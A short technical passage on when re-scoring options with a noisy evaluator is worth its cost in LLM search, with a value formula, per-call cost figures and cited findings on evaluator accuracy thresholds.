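A single new comparison is worth less than certainty, and its value falls as the evaluator's error grows. If the error in the new comparison has standard deviation n, the formula uses s² / √(s² + n²) in place of s. With a lead of 5 points, scoring both options once more is worth 10 cents when n is 0.1, but only 0.8 cents when n is 0.3. The two calls to Opus 5.5 cost 0.72 cents, so the net gain is over 9 cents with the more accurate evaluator but only 0.08 cents with the other, which the waiting time would outweigh.

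The formula assumes that errors vary between scores, so it overstates the value of repeated scoring when an evaluator always makes the same mistake. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends tree search only when the evaluator is at least 90% accurate. Chen, White and colleagues' experiments showed the same threshold, but it is not a general limit. Wei and colleagues suggest using 20% to 30% of the computation for evaluation, and choosing a simpler method such as re-ranking when scores poorly predict the final result.

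When a simulator can play every sequence of moves to its end, as in the fight with two attacks, running more simulations requires no model calls, so it is worth doing almost regardless of the stakes.
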